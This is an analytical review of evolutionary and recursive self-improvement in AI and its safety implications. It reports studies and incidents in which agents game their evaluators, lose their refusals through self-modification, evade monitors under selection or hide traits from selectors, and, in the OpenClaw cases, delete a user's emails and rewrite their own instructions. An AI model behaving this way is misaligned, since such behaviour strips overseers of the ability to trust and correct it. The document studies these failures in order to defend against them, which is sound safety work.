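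| Benchmark | Goal | Previous best | Recursive |
|---|---|---|---|
| NanoChat Autoresearch | Lowest error after five minutes of training on one GPU | 0.9372 bits per byte | 0.9109 bits per byte |
| NanoGPT Speedrun | Shortest training time to a fixed error | 79.7 seconds | 77.5 seconds |
| SOL-ExecBench | Speed of 235 GPU kernels, where 1 is the estimated optimum | 0.699 | 0.754 |

The NanoChat result is the most impressive of the three. The previous best came from autoresearch@home, a project in which several dozen people and hundreds of their agents worked on Karpathy's setup. Recursive's solution trained to the quality of Karpathy's original overnight run about 1.3 times as fast as the previous best. On the NanoGPT Speedrun, the improvement was under 3%.

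The system also did well from a much weaker start, a plain transformer. It reduced the error from 1.059 to 0.9344 bits per byte, slightly better than the community's best. That was well short of the 0.9109 it reached from Karpathy's tuned script, so it hadn't made up for the work people had put into that script. Recursive acknowledges that many of the public techniques may already have been in its language models' training data. The best solutions combined changes to the architecture, memory, optimiser and other settings, and no single change accounted for the gain.

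The company made these measurements itself. It tested the community's solution with ten random seeds, after removing minor reward hacks, which is better practice than relying on one run. It also released artefacts from its runs for others to inspect, but that isn't an independent replication. The comparisons are with the best public solutions, so they can't show how much the branches and combinations added to what the same language models could do without them.

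Independent work on similar benchmarks gives reason for caution about whether such results would hold at larger scale. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes 153 runs of 18 frontier models on an optimiser-focused version of the NanoGPT Speedrun. Some runs lasted up to eight days on eight GPUs. The company says it has no strong conviction that methods developed this way would scale or that developers would use them in real training.

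The June results don't meet Socher's own standard for recursive self-improvement. NDTV's *When AI Builds AI* reports his view that asking one AI to improve another isn't true recursive self-improvement, which requires an AI to generate, implement and validate ideas automatically and to recognise its own shortcomings. In *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research*, a conference talk with the same title as the company's post, Socher (2026) also distinguished self-improving research systems from short optimisation runs on NanoChat. The June system improved small models and kernels, but none of the three benchmarks measured whether it became better at research.

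Funding has grown faster than the published evidence. In July, Recursive announced a $410 million collaboration with Amazon's cloud business, and Amazon's press release still relied on the June benchmarks.

Sakana AI, the company behind ShinkaEvolve and evolutionary model merging, has a new Recursive Self-Improvement Lab. Turing Post, a newsletter, summarises Sakana's long-standing idea as creating better loops instead of using more compute. The company's earlier projects give this idea mixed support, since model merging worked without a large training run but simple sampling often did as well as ShinkaEvolve. The most useful evidence from the lab would be a loop that clearly beats simple sampling.

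### How strong the feedback is

"Recursive self-improvement" can mean any use of AI to improve AI, or only a fully automated process. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, uses the broader sense in the Los Angeles Times article *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* He points out that people have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next. He says early attempts to have models train and improve new ones brought minor gains but no big creative leaps. In the same article, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute says companies are now much closer to such leaps.

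Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, avoid the dispute by asking when progress would keep accelerating without any growth in human labour or training compute. They use elasticities, which give the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Let A be algorithmic efficiency, Ȧ the rate at which it improves, and C the capability of AI models. Progress accelerates by itself if

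ε(Ȧ, A) + ε(Ȧ, C) × ε(C, A) > 1.

The first term measures whether past discoveries make new ones easier or harder. The product measures the feedback through AI, in which better algorithms produce better models and better models find better algorithms. Suppose the first term is 0.4, a 1% rise in efficiency raises capability by 0.5%, and a 1% rise in capability speeds up discovery by 0.8%. The total is 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.8, which is below 1, so the growth rate falls over time. If a 1% rise in capability instead sped up discovery by 1.4%, the total would be 1.1 and growth would accelerate.

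In a rough calibration by Cunningham and colleagues, each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, would have to raise AI research productivity by at least 15%. They estimate that each point has raised it by about 9% since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, productivity would multiply by 2.4 at 9% per point and by about 4 at 15%. The feedback is therefore substantial but below the 15% threshold, although they say it has been getting stronger.

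The estimate relies on reported gains in engineers' productivity, which are easy to overstate. In a note published by METR (2026), a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, two of the economists call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a rapid and extended acceleration. The calculation is therefore evidence that self-sustaining acceleration hasn't happened so far, but a weak basis for predicting that it won't.

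Compute for experiments may limit evolutionary search in particular. If an agent proposes ten times as many training recipes but the developer can test no more than before, a better model helps only by proposing better recipes or by ranking them before the test. Cunningham and colleagues also consider that AI might become very good at some kinds of optimisation without becoming equally good at every kind of algorithmic improvement. That is a plausible risk for search with automatic evaluators, which works best where success is easy to score.

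Human work can be a bottleneck too. If AI makes 80% of a research process ten times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole process is only 3.6 times faster. Anthropic says human code review has already become a bottleneck at the company. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* argues that adding agents and compute also brings more repetition and wasted effort, so progress will look more linear than exponential. An archive that rejects near-duplicates might reduce the repetition, but it wouldn't speed up human review.

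Direct evidence about the pace at Anthropic conflicts. The company reported finding no sustained doubling in its rate of progress. According to Globaia, a third-party dashboard, METR's estimate for October 2026 was that progress there had about doubled. Globaia's explanation is that METR's benchmark figure is higher than Anthropic's mainly because it includes newer, unreleased models. A second-hand summary isn't enough to settle the disagreement, and by the same account, METR thought the public had to rely on METR's judgement more than would be ideal.

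Even a confirmed doubling wouldn't show that evolutionary search caused it, since better coding assistance or more compute could have the same effect. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how fast their algorithmic efficiency is growing, how they divide research spending between people, data and compute, and what share of technical advances AI produces. To measure the role of evolutionary search, companies would also have to report how many of those advances descended from earlier candidates, and how many came from candidates that weren't the best at the time.

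## How selection changes the safety problem

Evolutionary search can make an AI system less safe even if it adds little capability, because it changes the system many times without a person choosing each change. Most of the resulting risks also arise in gradient-based training. The clearest exception is a population of agents that copy themselves, where one type can spread just because it copies well. There is no public evidence that a leading developer runs such a population.

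### Faults in the evaluator

Selection rewards whatever the evaluator measures, so exploiting a fault in the evaluator works as well as solving the task. In Oved and colleagues' tests, one evolved scheduling program beat its rivals by leaving out most of the transactions. Some agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine also gamed their own evaluation.

A long search is likely to produce a candidate that exploits a fault in the scoring by accident. If each candidate has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so, a search of 1,000 candidates has a 63% chance of including at least one that does. Choosing the best of 1,000 independent attempts carries the same risk. Inheritance adds to the risk because the exploiting candidate becomes a parent, and its descendants can exploit the fault more fully.

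RL has the same problem. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) describes an agent trained to collect points in a boat-racing game. The agent learned to circle the same three targets, crashing into other boats and catching fire, and it outscored agents that followed the course.

A faulty evaluator therefore creates the same kind of risk with or without evolution, and evolution doesn't clearly make that risk worse. AlphaEvolve needs thousands of candidates, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero's RL used 5.3 million attempts. In a very small test by Qiu and colleagues that rewarded short answers, RL sometimes produced nonsense, but evolution strategies did not.

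### Safety lost during self-improvement

Selection doesn't protect a trait that the evaluator doesn't measure. If each rewrite of an agent's prompt has a 1% chance of damaging a safety rule, and no test detects the damage, the rule has about a 37% chance of surviving 100 successive rewrites.

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) looked for losses of this kind in agents that change themselves. They use "misevolution" to mean self-improvement that goes wrong in unintended ways, and they tested four routes to it, through changes to the model, memory, tools and workflow.

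On the model route, the agents changed their own weights. The tests covered three systems built on models with 7 to 70 billion weights. In Absolute-Zero, a model writes coding tasks and learns to solve them; AgentGen generates environments and trains an agent on planning tasks in them; and SEAgent learns to use a computer by concentrating on its recent failures. Safety fell in all three, even when the self-written training data contained nothing openly harmful. The decline was gradual over 200 steps of Absolute-Zero training. SEAgent stopped refusing some harmful instructions and stopped avoiding phishing websites. Additional safety training raised one Absolute-Zero model's rate of safe responses from 59.5% to only 62.75%, still below its original level.

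The Absolute-Zero results are weaker evidence about finished assistants, because those models started from base versions without the usual safety training. But the AgentGen model started from a version trained to follow instructions.

In the memory experiments, the weights stayed fixed. A coding agent worked through SWE-bench Verified three times and wrote down strategies from its attempts. Shao and colleagues then put those strategies in its prompt and asked it to write malicious code. In a separate test, they gave seven models records of past cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, and checked whether the models copied actions that had earned good feedback but would now harm someone. One medical agent, for example, told a person who had been shot to breathe deeply.

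A program called AFlow searched for a better workflow, or sequence of model calls, for coding. It tried 20 rounds of changes and scored them on programming problems.

| Route | Measure | Before | After | With an added safety instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory, coding agent | Malicious requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory, coding agent | Malicious requests carried out | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
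| Memory, average of seven models | Harmful choices in 40 cases | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |
| Workflow | Malicious requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Malicious requests carried out | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The 71.8% result shows that misleading memories can have a powerful effect, but not how often agents would acquire them, because the researchers wrote them by hand. The researchers also simulated 100 rounds of customer service in which an agent built up its own memory. Between rounds 50 and 60, the agent granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds bring good ratings. Its behaviour stayed stable until round 60 and then suddenly got much worse.

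In a test of tool creation and reuse, eight models each handled 25 pairs of tasks, in which they could write a tool for the first task and reuse it for the second, where security mattered. On average, 65.5% of the second tasks ended unsafely, ranging from 56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 76% for GPT-4o. Some failures came from faulty tools and others from careless use of sound ones. Another test hid malicious code in popular software projects, and the best of six models refused only 7.3% of these projects. Asking that model to check for safety first raised its refusal rate to 69%.

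### How much of the harm comes from selection

Most of the misevolution results don't involve selection among competing candidates. The model route trains a model further on data it generated itself, and the memory and tool routes add material to a single agent. The tool tests also lack a comparison with agents that write a new script each time, and those agents might make the same mistakes.

AFlow selects among candidate workflows, but selection may have done harm only by choosing an ordinary scaffold. The winning workflow makes three attempts and picks one, often the most detailed. If the original agent had a 36.3% chance of refusing any request, three independent attempts would all be refusals 4.8% of the time, close to the measured 5.6%. Real refusals are less independent because some requests are more obviously harmful than others, so retries alone probably explain less of the drop in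 refusals. Still, an engineer who added three attempts by hand to improve coding scores might have caused much of the same harm.

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) isolates selection better. It placed 20 copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, differing only in their system prompts, in a market for answers to arithmetic problems. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer. One version of the market fined agents 500 units for each wrong answer, and the other charged them one unit per token of output. The program replaced bankrupt agents with new ones, whose prompts were rewritten from those of the five most profitable agents. In a control group, the program still copied and rewrote prompts but chose at random which agents to copy and which to remove.

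At first, the average agent used about 309 tokens per answer. In the market that charged for tokens, it would have lost 209 units a round and gone bankrupt in the fifth, but selection quickly changed this.

| Condition | Accuracy, round 1 | Accuracy, round 25 | Tokens, round 1 | Tokens, round 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charge per token | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
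| Random selection | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

Accuracy collapsed in the token market, although nobody charged for it, because the model needs to write out its working to get the answer right. In the control group, accuracy rose if anything, which rules out the rewriting as the cause. The agents couldn't have been scheming, because they had no memory, received no feedback and didn't know the payment rule.

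Pilgrim and colleagues chose a task where they already knew that accuracy depends on length, so the direction of their result isn't surprising. The result is good evidence that selection can destroy a trait that isn't scored, but Barzdukas and colleagues' RL experiment showed that gradient training can do this too. Forgetting may be worse with evolution strategies because they drift randomly, although the evidence is mixed.

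### Control and creativity

Novelty-seeking is harder to steer than a search for high scores, because the developer doesn't specify what the result should be. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, separate three things that can come apart:

- **The ideal objective** is what the developer really wants, including safety.
- **The explicit incentives** are what the algorithm rewards, such as being different from earlier candidates.
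- **The agent incentives** are what the resulting agents pursue, if they can learn.

In ordinary training, the explicit incentive is usually a direct translation of the ideal objective, such as accuracy for a classifier, whereas in open-ended search it is a guess about which conditions will eventually produce something good. Biological evolution illustrates the problem if we imagine that someone wanted it to produce beneficial intelligence. Its explicit incentives were survival and reproduction. Humans acquired desires that used to serve both, such as hunger and sexual desire, and can now satisfy them in ways that don't.

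Ecoffet and colleagues think this gap can be good as well as bad. They argue that much of what people value, including love and justice, comes from humans going beyond what evolution rewarded. They also compare two societies, one where scientists study whatever they like and share everything, and one where a central agency controls what they study and share. The controlled society would probably make much less progress, but the free one might publish a recipe for a biological weapon.

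The evidence on whether people can steer evolutionary processes is mixed. Breeders produced tame foxes in only 30 generations. But "killer bees" came from an attempt to increase honey production, and the cane toads released in Australia did great ecological damage without solving the intended problem. The fox breeders could choose which animals to breed in every generation, while the bees and toads reproduced on their own.

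A search may also have to try a dangerous candidate to discover that it is dangerous. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest a simple benchmark for this problem: novelty search must find as many new robot behaviours as possible without ever testing one that hits a wall. They also suggest stopping a search partway and continuing it several times from the same point with different random seeds. If the results differ greatly, the developer has little control over them. They make few confident recommendations, which seems right given how little anyone had tested by 2020.

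Ordinary RL also carries this risk, but to a lesser degree, because its reward keeps directing the agent toward a stated task. The risk comes from open-endedness rather than selection, and the paper's definition of open-ended search includes gradient-based methods.

### Hendrycks's argument that selection favours selfish AI

Hendrycks is concerned with the whole population of AI systems in the economy, not with one developer's search. His argument has two premises:

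1. Natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development.
2. Natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour.

He concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish, by which he means that they will spread their own information at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to.

In support of the first premise, he argues that AI agents will meet Lewontin's conditions. Companies will adapt agents to different uses, base new ones on old ones, and copy the most successful. Competition will push companies to hand more decisions to agents, because agents cost less than people, and companies that hold back will lose. An agent told not to *get caught* breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it, so it will often do better. AI generations could be as short as minutes, so all this could happen quickly.

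Lewontin's conditions are easy to meet, which limits what we can conclude from them. Hendrycks applies them to languages, car designs and web browsers. Chrome spread because it had features people wanted, so selection among products doesn't in itself weaken human control. To argue that selection among AIs would weaken it, Hendrycks must also show that competition rewards agents that are harder to control. His main evidence is that AI has moved from readable rules to networks that nobody fully understands, because the networks perform better. He is right about that trend, but it shows companies giving up transparency for performance and doesn't yet show agents escaping control.

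For the second premise, he goes through the usual explanations of altruism in nature and argues that they won't protect humans. Reciprocity lasts only while we have something to offer in return. Kin selection favours helping a relative when

rb > c,

where r is how closely related the two are, b is the benefit to the relative and c is the cost to the helper. With r near zero between humans and AIs, it gives AIs no reason to help us. (Hendrycks states the inequality the wrong way round, but his conclusion follows from the correct version.) Groups made up only of AIs would outcompete mixed groups if the humans added nothing. Moral reasoning would help only if there are moral truths, they are good for humans, and AIs act on them.

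These are good reasons not to expect altruism to evolve by itself, at least once AIs no longer need people. The argument is weaker in its broad use of "selfish". Hendrycks applies the word to an AI that automates a task and leaves someone jobless, even if it has no idea what a human is. He also acknowledges that selfishness doesn't necessarily involve seeking power. Selection could therefore favour selfish AI in his sense without producing the kind of agent that takes control from humans.

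### Whether breeding is a better comparison

A developer who chooses what to copy changes which traits spread. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, compare AI development with domestication. Aggression may help a wild animal leave more offspring, but an aggressive animal leaves fewer when a breeder selects for docility. The genes for docility then spread, which makes them "selfish" in the technical sense without making the animal selfish.

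They also argue, following the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, that a process can be more or less Darwinian. It is less so when intelligent designers make large planned changes and borrow ideas freely between lineages, as happens in AI development. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) goes further and argues that selection for usefulness makes AI submissive and sycophantic instead of domineering. Hendrycks also expects sycophancy, because an AI that only seems useful can spread as well as a useful one.

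The breeding objection defeats the argument in its general form, because Lewontin's conditions alone don't make selfish agents likely if a developer controls copying. Hendrycks replies that developers have less control over copying than it seems. Developers under competitive pressure will select for whatever sells, and a careful developer may lose to a careless one. Once people depend on an agent, it may be too late to withdraw it. An agent that understands its situation can also hide unwanted traits from whoever is selecting.

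The last reply is the strongest, because a fox can't work out that the breeder rewards tameness and pretend to be tame. But the same problem arises with RL, so it isn't specific to evolution. The reply about competition depends on how markets treat unsafe products. Boudry and Friederich point to nuclear energy and aviation as other risky technologies to learn from, and argue that even ruthless competition between companies isn't blind selection.

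Breeding can also have harmful side effects. People bred pugs for flat faces and got dogs that struggle to breathe. When people choose what gets copied, selfishness is less likely, but traits that nobody checks can still get worse.

### When nobody controls the copying

Both sides agree that AIs that reproduce without human supervision could be dangerous. Boudry and Friederich call this "going feral" and say it could gravely endanger human societies. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), in which Boudry restates his case, also accepts that natural selection can produce selfish creatures in software.

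In a population of agents that copy themselves, a type can spread just by copying itself faster. Suppose 1% of agents make 1.1 copies per round on average and the rest make exactly one. The faster type will be the majority after 49 rounds, even if it is no better at any task. In Tierra, an artificial-life system that Ecoffet and colleagues describe, small programs copied themselves in a shared computer memory. Parasites evolved, and then parasites of those parasites.

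This risk doesn't arise in ordinary gradient training, where the training program controls how the weights change. It also doesn't arise in systems like AlphaEvolve, where candidates don't copy themselves and a program written by developers selects which candidates become parents.

People could still gradually lose control over copying. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) models AIs that design their own successors, so later systems depend on how successfully earlier ones spread their descendants. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) considers what happens if people have to make sacrifices to keep favouring helpful AIs. When everyone shares the benefits equally, people who avoid the sacrifice do better, so the behaviour that keeps AI aligned may die out. Its model also implies that human control can't guarantee alignment after that control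 ends. These are theoretical results and don't show how likely either process is.

### Readable changes and recorded ancestry

Evolutionary search can also make some problems easier to trace. When it changes code or prompts, a person can read each change, and an archive can record which candidate came from which. If one agent has a harmful change, the developer can then find all its descendants. Gradient training is harder to trace this way because each step may alter billions of weights. Saved copies of the weights can show roughly when a behaviour changed, but not which weights mattered.

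Such records have already been useful in experiments. Shao and colleagues used the customer-service agent's logs to find the refund before its collapse. Pilgrim and colleagues found that in eight of the ten runs that charged for tokens, every surviving agent descended from one founder.

Shao and colleagues recommend a permanent log of every self-modification, a safety test before each change takes effect, and a way to roll back to an earlier version known to be safe. Rolling back is simple when only the prompt or tools have changed, but it can't undo what the agent has already done.

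People can read a change and still miss the danger in it. AFlow's final workflow looked harmless, and a search with thousands of candidates produces more code than people can review. Ecoffet and colleagues also warn that open-ended search might invent network designs that existing methods can't explain. An archive keeps old candidates available as parents, so a fault can return after the current agent is replaced if the search can still build on the ancestor where the fault began.

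## Which safety work to prioritise under each scenario

Most safety work today concerns models trained by gradient descent, and that work should still get most of the effort if evolutionary methods are marginal or only a component. As these methods become more important, developers have to test more often and test more than the model. If variation and selection became the main route to new capability, an evaluation of one finished model would be weak evidence about the systems descended from it.

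If evolutionary and open-ended methods are marginal, they give no reason to shift effort between kinds of safety work. Developers would still have to retest systems they change after release in ordinary ways, such as adding tools or doing more RL. The other two scenarios matter because each kind of safety work relies on an assumption that selection can break.

| Safety work | Assumption that may fail | If these methods are a component | If they are the main route |
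|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment training | The weights stay fixed afterwards | Keeps most of its value | Loses value where weights evolve, unless developers repeat it |
| Interpretability | There is one fixed set of weights to study | Keeps most of its value | Loses value where weights or architectures evolve |
| Pre-release evaluation | There is a single release date | Needs repeating after large changes | One-off tests lose most of their value, and continuous tests gain |
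| Monitoring | Reviewers can understand and keep up with what agents do | Gains some value | Gains the most, if automatic monitors can handle the volume |
| Safety cases for training runs | The developer knows the training objective | Must also cover the search | Harder to write but more valuable |
| Legal compute thresholds | Capability tracks training compute | Miss some gains | Lose much of their value |

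### Training and inspecting the weights

Alignment training uses gradient descent to make a model behave as its developer intends, for instance by rewarding it for refusing dangerous requests. How well its effects survive selection depends on which part of the system evolves. Every agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive calls the same model, so training that model to refuse to write malware affects all of them. A search that changes the weights can undo this training, so developers would have to check each generation or repeat the training. Even with fixed weights, Shao and colleagues saw refusals fall after changes to memory and workflow.

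Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a network, such as which internal activity accompanies a lie. Suppose they build a lie detector for one model. It can run inside any scaffold that uses the model, although it may be less accurate on long prompts unlike those used to build it. Scaffold evolution partly makes up for any lost accuracy by putting plans and lessons into text files and code, which people can read without interpretability tools. If the weights change, the researchers have to check the detector again, and if the architecture changes, they may need a new one.

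### Evaluation, monitoring and safety cases

Pre-release evaluation works best when evaluators test the same system that people will use. If evolutionary selection is one component of AI development, developers can keep the same tests and repeat them after large changes. If it is the main route to new capabilities, the most capable candidate may exist inside the company long before any release, so testing has to begin while the search is running.

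Monitoring means reading an agent's reasoning and actions as it works. It is the most robust of the six because it doesn't need fixed weights. But if 1,000 agents each produce 50,000 words of reasoning and logs a day, and a person can read 120,000 words in a working day, reading everything would take more than 400 people, so automatic monitors would have to do most of the reading.

Selection can also defeat a monitor. If an alarm lowers a candidate's fitness, the search favours candidates that don't set off alarms, including any that misbehave in ways the monitor can't detect. RL that penalises alarms has the same problem. A developer should therefore keep at least one monitor whose results never affect the score.

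A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. One written before a training run would have to argue that the run won't produce a dangerous system, or that the developer would notice in time. This is easier when the developer knows what the run rewards. In novelty search, or in training on tasks that a program keeps generating, the developer can predict little about the result from the objective, so the argument has to cover the process, including what candidates can reach, which tests they face and what would make the developer stop the run.

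### A scaffold that improves after the model passes

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) covers systems that adapt their own harness, or scaffold, during deployment. This adaptation is a problem for pre-release evaluation.

Suppose a developer won't release an agent that completes more than 20% of a set of simulated cyberattacks. Each attack has five independent steps, and the agent succeeds at each step 70% of the time. It completes 0.7⁵, or 17%, of the attacks, so it passes. An automatic search then improves the agent's scaffold on ordinary programming tasks, and each change it keeps also happens to raise the success rate on each attack step by one percentage point.

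| Changes kept | Success at each step | Attacks completed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 17% |
| 3 | 73% | 21% |
| 5 | 75% | 24% |
| 10 | 80% | 33% |
| 15 | 85% | 44% |

The agent passes the limit at the third change, although its weights have not changed since the evaluators tested it. A developer who retests after every five changes would find out when the agent completes 24% of the attacks, and one who retests after every ten would find out at 33%. A developer could also leave a margin by releasing the agent only if it completes no more than about 6% of the attacks, which would keep it under 20% after 15 such changes.

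Scaffolds have produced both large and negligible gains. The Darwin Gödel Machine's evolved scaffold helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet greatly on SWE-bench Verified but hardly at all on Polyglot. Testing a model with the best available scaffold would make later gains less surprising, but it can't measure gains from scaffolds that nobody has found yet.

### What the compute thresholds cover

Laws in the EU, California and New York use training compute to decide which models need the most attention. All three address some later changes to a model, but none clearly addresses improvements to its scaffold.

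| | EU | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold (operations) | Over 10²⁵, presumed to pose systemic risk | Over 10²⁶ | Over 10²⁶ |
| Later changes by the developer | Still the same model, with continuous risk assessment | New report for a "substantially modified" version | New report for a "substantially modified" version |
| Changes by another company | Full duties only if the change uses over a third of the original training compute | Covered if its own training reaches the threshold | Not covered if it only builds applications on the model |

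The K2 Team's largest model used up to about 4 × 10²⁵ operations before RL, so it could be above the EU threshold and below the American ones.

The EU rules come from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). According to its *General FAQ*, the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. The Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026, but its guidelines aren't legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

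California counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, RL or "other material modifications" towards its threshold, according to AGORA's copy of *California SB 53* (2025). Large developers must explain how they decide when a model has changed enough to need a new report. A developer could include scaffold changes in that test, but the law doesn't expressly require it. Large developers must also summarise any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally and send these summaries to the state, normally every three months. The summaries could cover a risky search before its results reach the public.

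Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that New York amended its RAISE Act to follow California's definition of a frontier model. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the law exempts companies that only build applications. A start-up that evolved agents around a rented model would therefore have no duties as a frontier developer in New York, however capable its agents became.

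Scaffold search uses so little compute that lowering the compute thresholds wouldn't capture it. GEPA's longest prompt search on Qwen3 8B used about 7,000 attempts. If we assume 10,000 tokens per attempt and two operations per weight per token, the search took about 10¹⁸ operations, one ten-millionth of the EU threshold. Yet evolving prompts raised the model's average score about as much as switching to GPT-4.1 Mini did.

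The EU's method of counting training compute fits evolutionary training surprisingly well. If a developer generates 100 samples of private training data and keeps the best ten, it must count the compute for all 100. If it merges several models, it must count the training of each. It may leave out evaluations that are "purely diagnostic", but a fitness test isn't purely diagnostic, because its result decides which candidates have descendants. The developer may also leave out experiments that help only through lessons learnt by humans. That exclusion would cover much of Primer's search, since researchers studied the result and picked out two useful changes. On a literal reading, it wouldn't cover a search that passes its discoveries straight into the next training run. As far as the published guidance shows, regulators haven't had to settle such cases yet.

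California may revise its definitions, which its Department of Technology must review every year from 2027. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training if the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can check. Those criteria favour thresholds based on compute, which developers can estimate in advance, over thresholds based on capability after months of scaffold changes. If selection remains one component of capability gains, compute is still a reasonable way to find the base models that the strongest agents depend on. If selection became the main route to those gains, a small model and a long search could produce a dangerous system that no threshold covers.

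### Why one certificate may not be enough

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* that open-ended systems need their own safety research before wide deployment. They infer from Hughes and colleagues' definition of open-endedness that a developer can't rely on certifying such a system once.

They write the expected harm from an artefact A, as judged by an observer at time t, as R_t(A), and call A acceptably safe if R_t(A) is at most some limit ε. Certification fails if an artefact at time t′ meets the limit but a later one, at time t*, does not:

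R_t(A_t′) ≤ ε and R_t(A_t*) > ε.

This formula describes only dangers that the observer can already foresee, because both estimates use what the observer knows at time t. It misses the more worrying case of an artefact that looks safe at time t but turns out to be harmful. The definition of open-endedness implies only that some later artefacts will be harder to predict, not that they will be more harmful. A program that endlessly composed new music could meet the definition without hurting anyone. The argument is still a good reason to repeat safety tests when the artefacts are agents or scientific discoveries.

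Sheth and colleagues also claim that speed, novelty and safety form an "impossible triangle", in which improving any two necessarily makes the third worse. They don't prove this, and a faster and more accurate safety test could improve all three. Their example is OpenClaw, an agent system with more than 5,400 shared add-ons, in which a security audit found 512 vulnerabilities. This shows that safety work can fall behind fast growth, but not that the trade-off is unavoidable.

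Their other examples come from agents that are only partly open-ended. One OpenClaw agent deleted a user's emails after its memory management dropped an instruction to ask first. Another set up a nightly job that added instructions to its own configuration file, and people noticed the change in its behaviour only two weeks later. Neither incident required a population or an archive, so both are reasons to check all long-running agents continuously.

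The paper's proposals include monitors that use little compute and pass suspicious cases to more capable ones, "complexity budgets" that limit how much successive artefacts can change, and tests that become harder as the system improves. It also calls for mandatory audits of sufficiently capable systems. These are research directions, and the paper doesn't test any of them.

### Safeguards for selection

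A protected evaluator keeps its scoring code and answers where candidates can't read or change them. When the Darwin Gödel Machine team tried part of this, gaming became less frequent but didn't stop. Protection also doesn't correct an evaluator that measures the wrong thing. Oved and colleagues' scheduling task had that problem, and the remedy was to require complete schedules.

Developers should run safety tests on every generation and keep some of those tests out of the search. If a developer rejects every candidate that fails a test, the test becomes part of selection, and unsafe candidates can get through by luck. If each unsafe candidate has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 20 passes is 64%. A second, independent test with the same error rate, used only on candidates that passed the first, would reduce this to about 5%.

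In the closest experiment, Shao and colleagues tested models on projects containing hidden malicious code. The best model refused far more often when asked to check for safety first, though it still let through almost a third of the malicious projects. Checks before a change can therefore help a lot, but this check wasn't a held-out test applied across generations.

Records of ancestry have helped researchers trace what happened in several experiments. There is less evidence on using them to remove a faulty ancestor and everything that inherited the fault. In systems like AlphaEvolve, this requires a record of everything in the prompt, not just the parent program, because the language model also sees other programs as inspiration and may copy code from them.

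Developers can also limit what an agent may edit. The Hyperagents experiments did not let agents edit the language model, tasks or evaluator, but didn't measure how much this improved safety. The OpenClaw agent that rewrote its own instructions shows why such limits might be useful. A simple version would require a person to approve changes to permissions, safety rules or logging.

Re-evaluating a system after a set amount of change, as in the cyberattack example, appears to be untested as a safeguard. The main difficulty is deciding how to measure change. Counting edited lines would miss a one-line edit that deletes a safety rule, so a developer would do better to retest after a set number of accepted changes or a set gain in capability, whichever comes first. Any change to permissions or safety rules should trigger a test immediately.

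### What developers would have to disclose

Outsiders can't yet tell how far research automation has changed the situation. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, RAND, October 2026) finds that AI already automates significant parts of AI research, but that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors.

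For now, this is evidence against the view that evolutionary search is the main route to new capabilities, though it covers only disclosed systems. Evolutionary search could still become the main route while people set the agenda, if they chose the goals and the search produced most of the improvements.

Sarma and colleagues report that frontier laboratories don't systematically disclose how much of their research they have automated, how much compute goes to AI-directed experiments, or how much of their models' improvement comes from AI-generated ideas. The last figure would be the most useful for choosing between the three answers, especially if companies also recorded which earlier ideas each one built on. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* reports that disclosure rules cover very little of the information that would help outsiders follow automated AI research,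 and recommends publishing most of that information.

The RAND paper also treats research agents as a security problem. These agents have an insider's access to a company's code, data and models, so an attacker who compromised one could subtly influence later systems. In an evolutionary search, a malicious change to an early candidate could reach many descendants, so access controls and ancestry records are more valuable together. Sarma and colleagues propose policy options intended to work across a range of plausible paths for AI development. This is sensible when the evidence is so incomplete, and it favours measures, such as better reporting, that are useful under all three answers.

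### The case for staying with gradient-trained models

If base models supply most capability, most safety work should continue to focus on gradient-trained models. The European Commission says essentially all general-purpose models today are trained with backpropagation. Evolved prompts and scaffolds depend on such models, and on Polyglot a better model helped more than the whole evolutionary search. A fault in a widely used model can also affect every product built on it, while a fault in one scaffold affects only the systems that use or inherit it.

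Specialists in evolutionary safety might also duplicate existing work, since RL needs protected evaluators too and ordinary agents with memory also need repeated testing. A separate field would be most useful for problems that arise because systems descend from earlier versions, such as faults that return from an archive, and for populations of agents that copy themselves. No leading developer is publicly known to run such populations.

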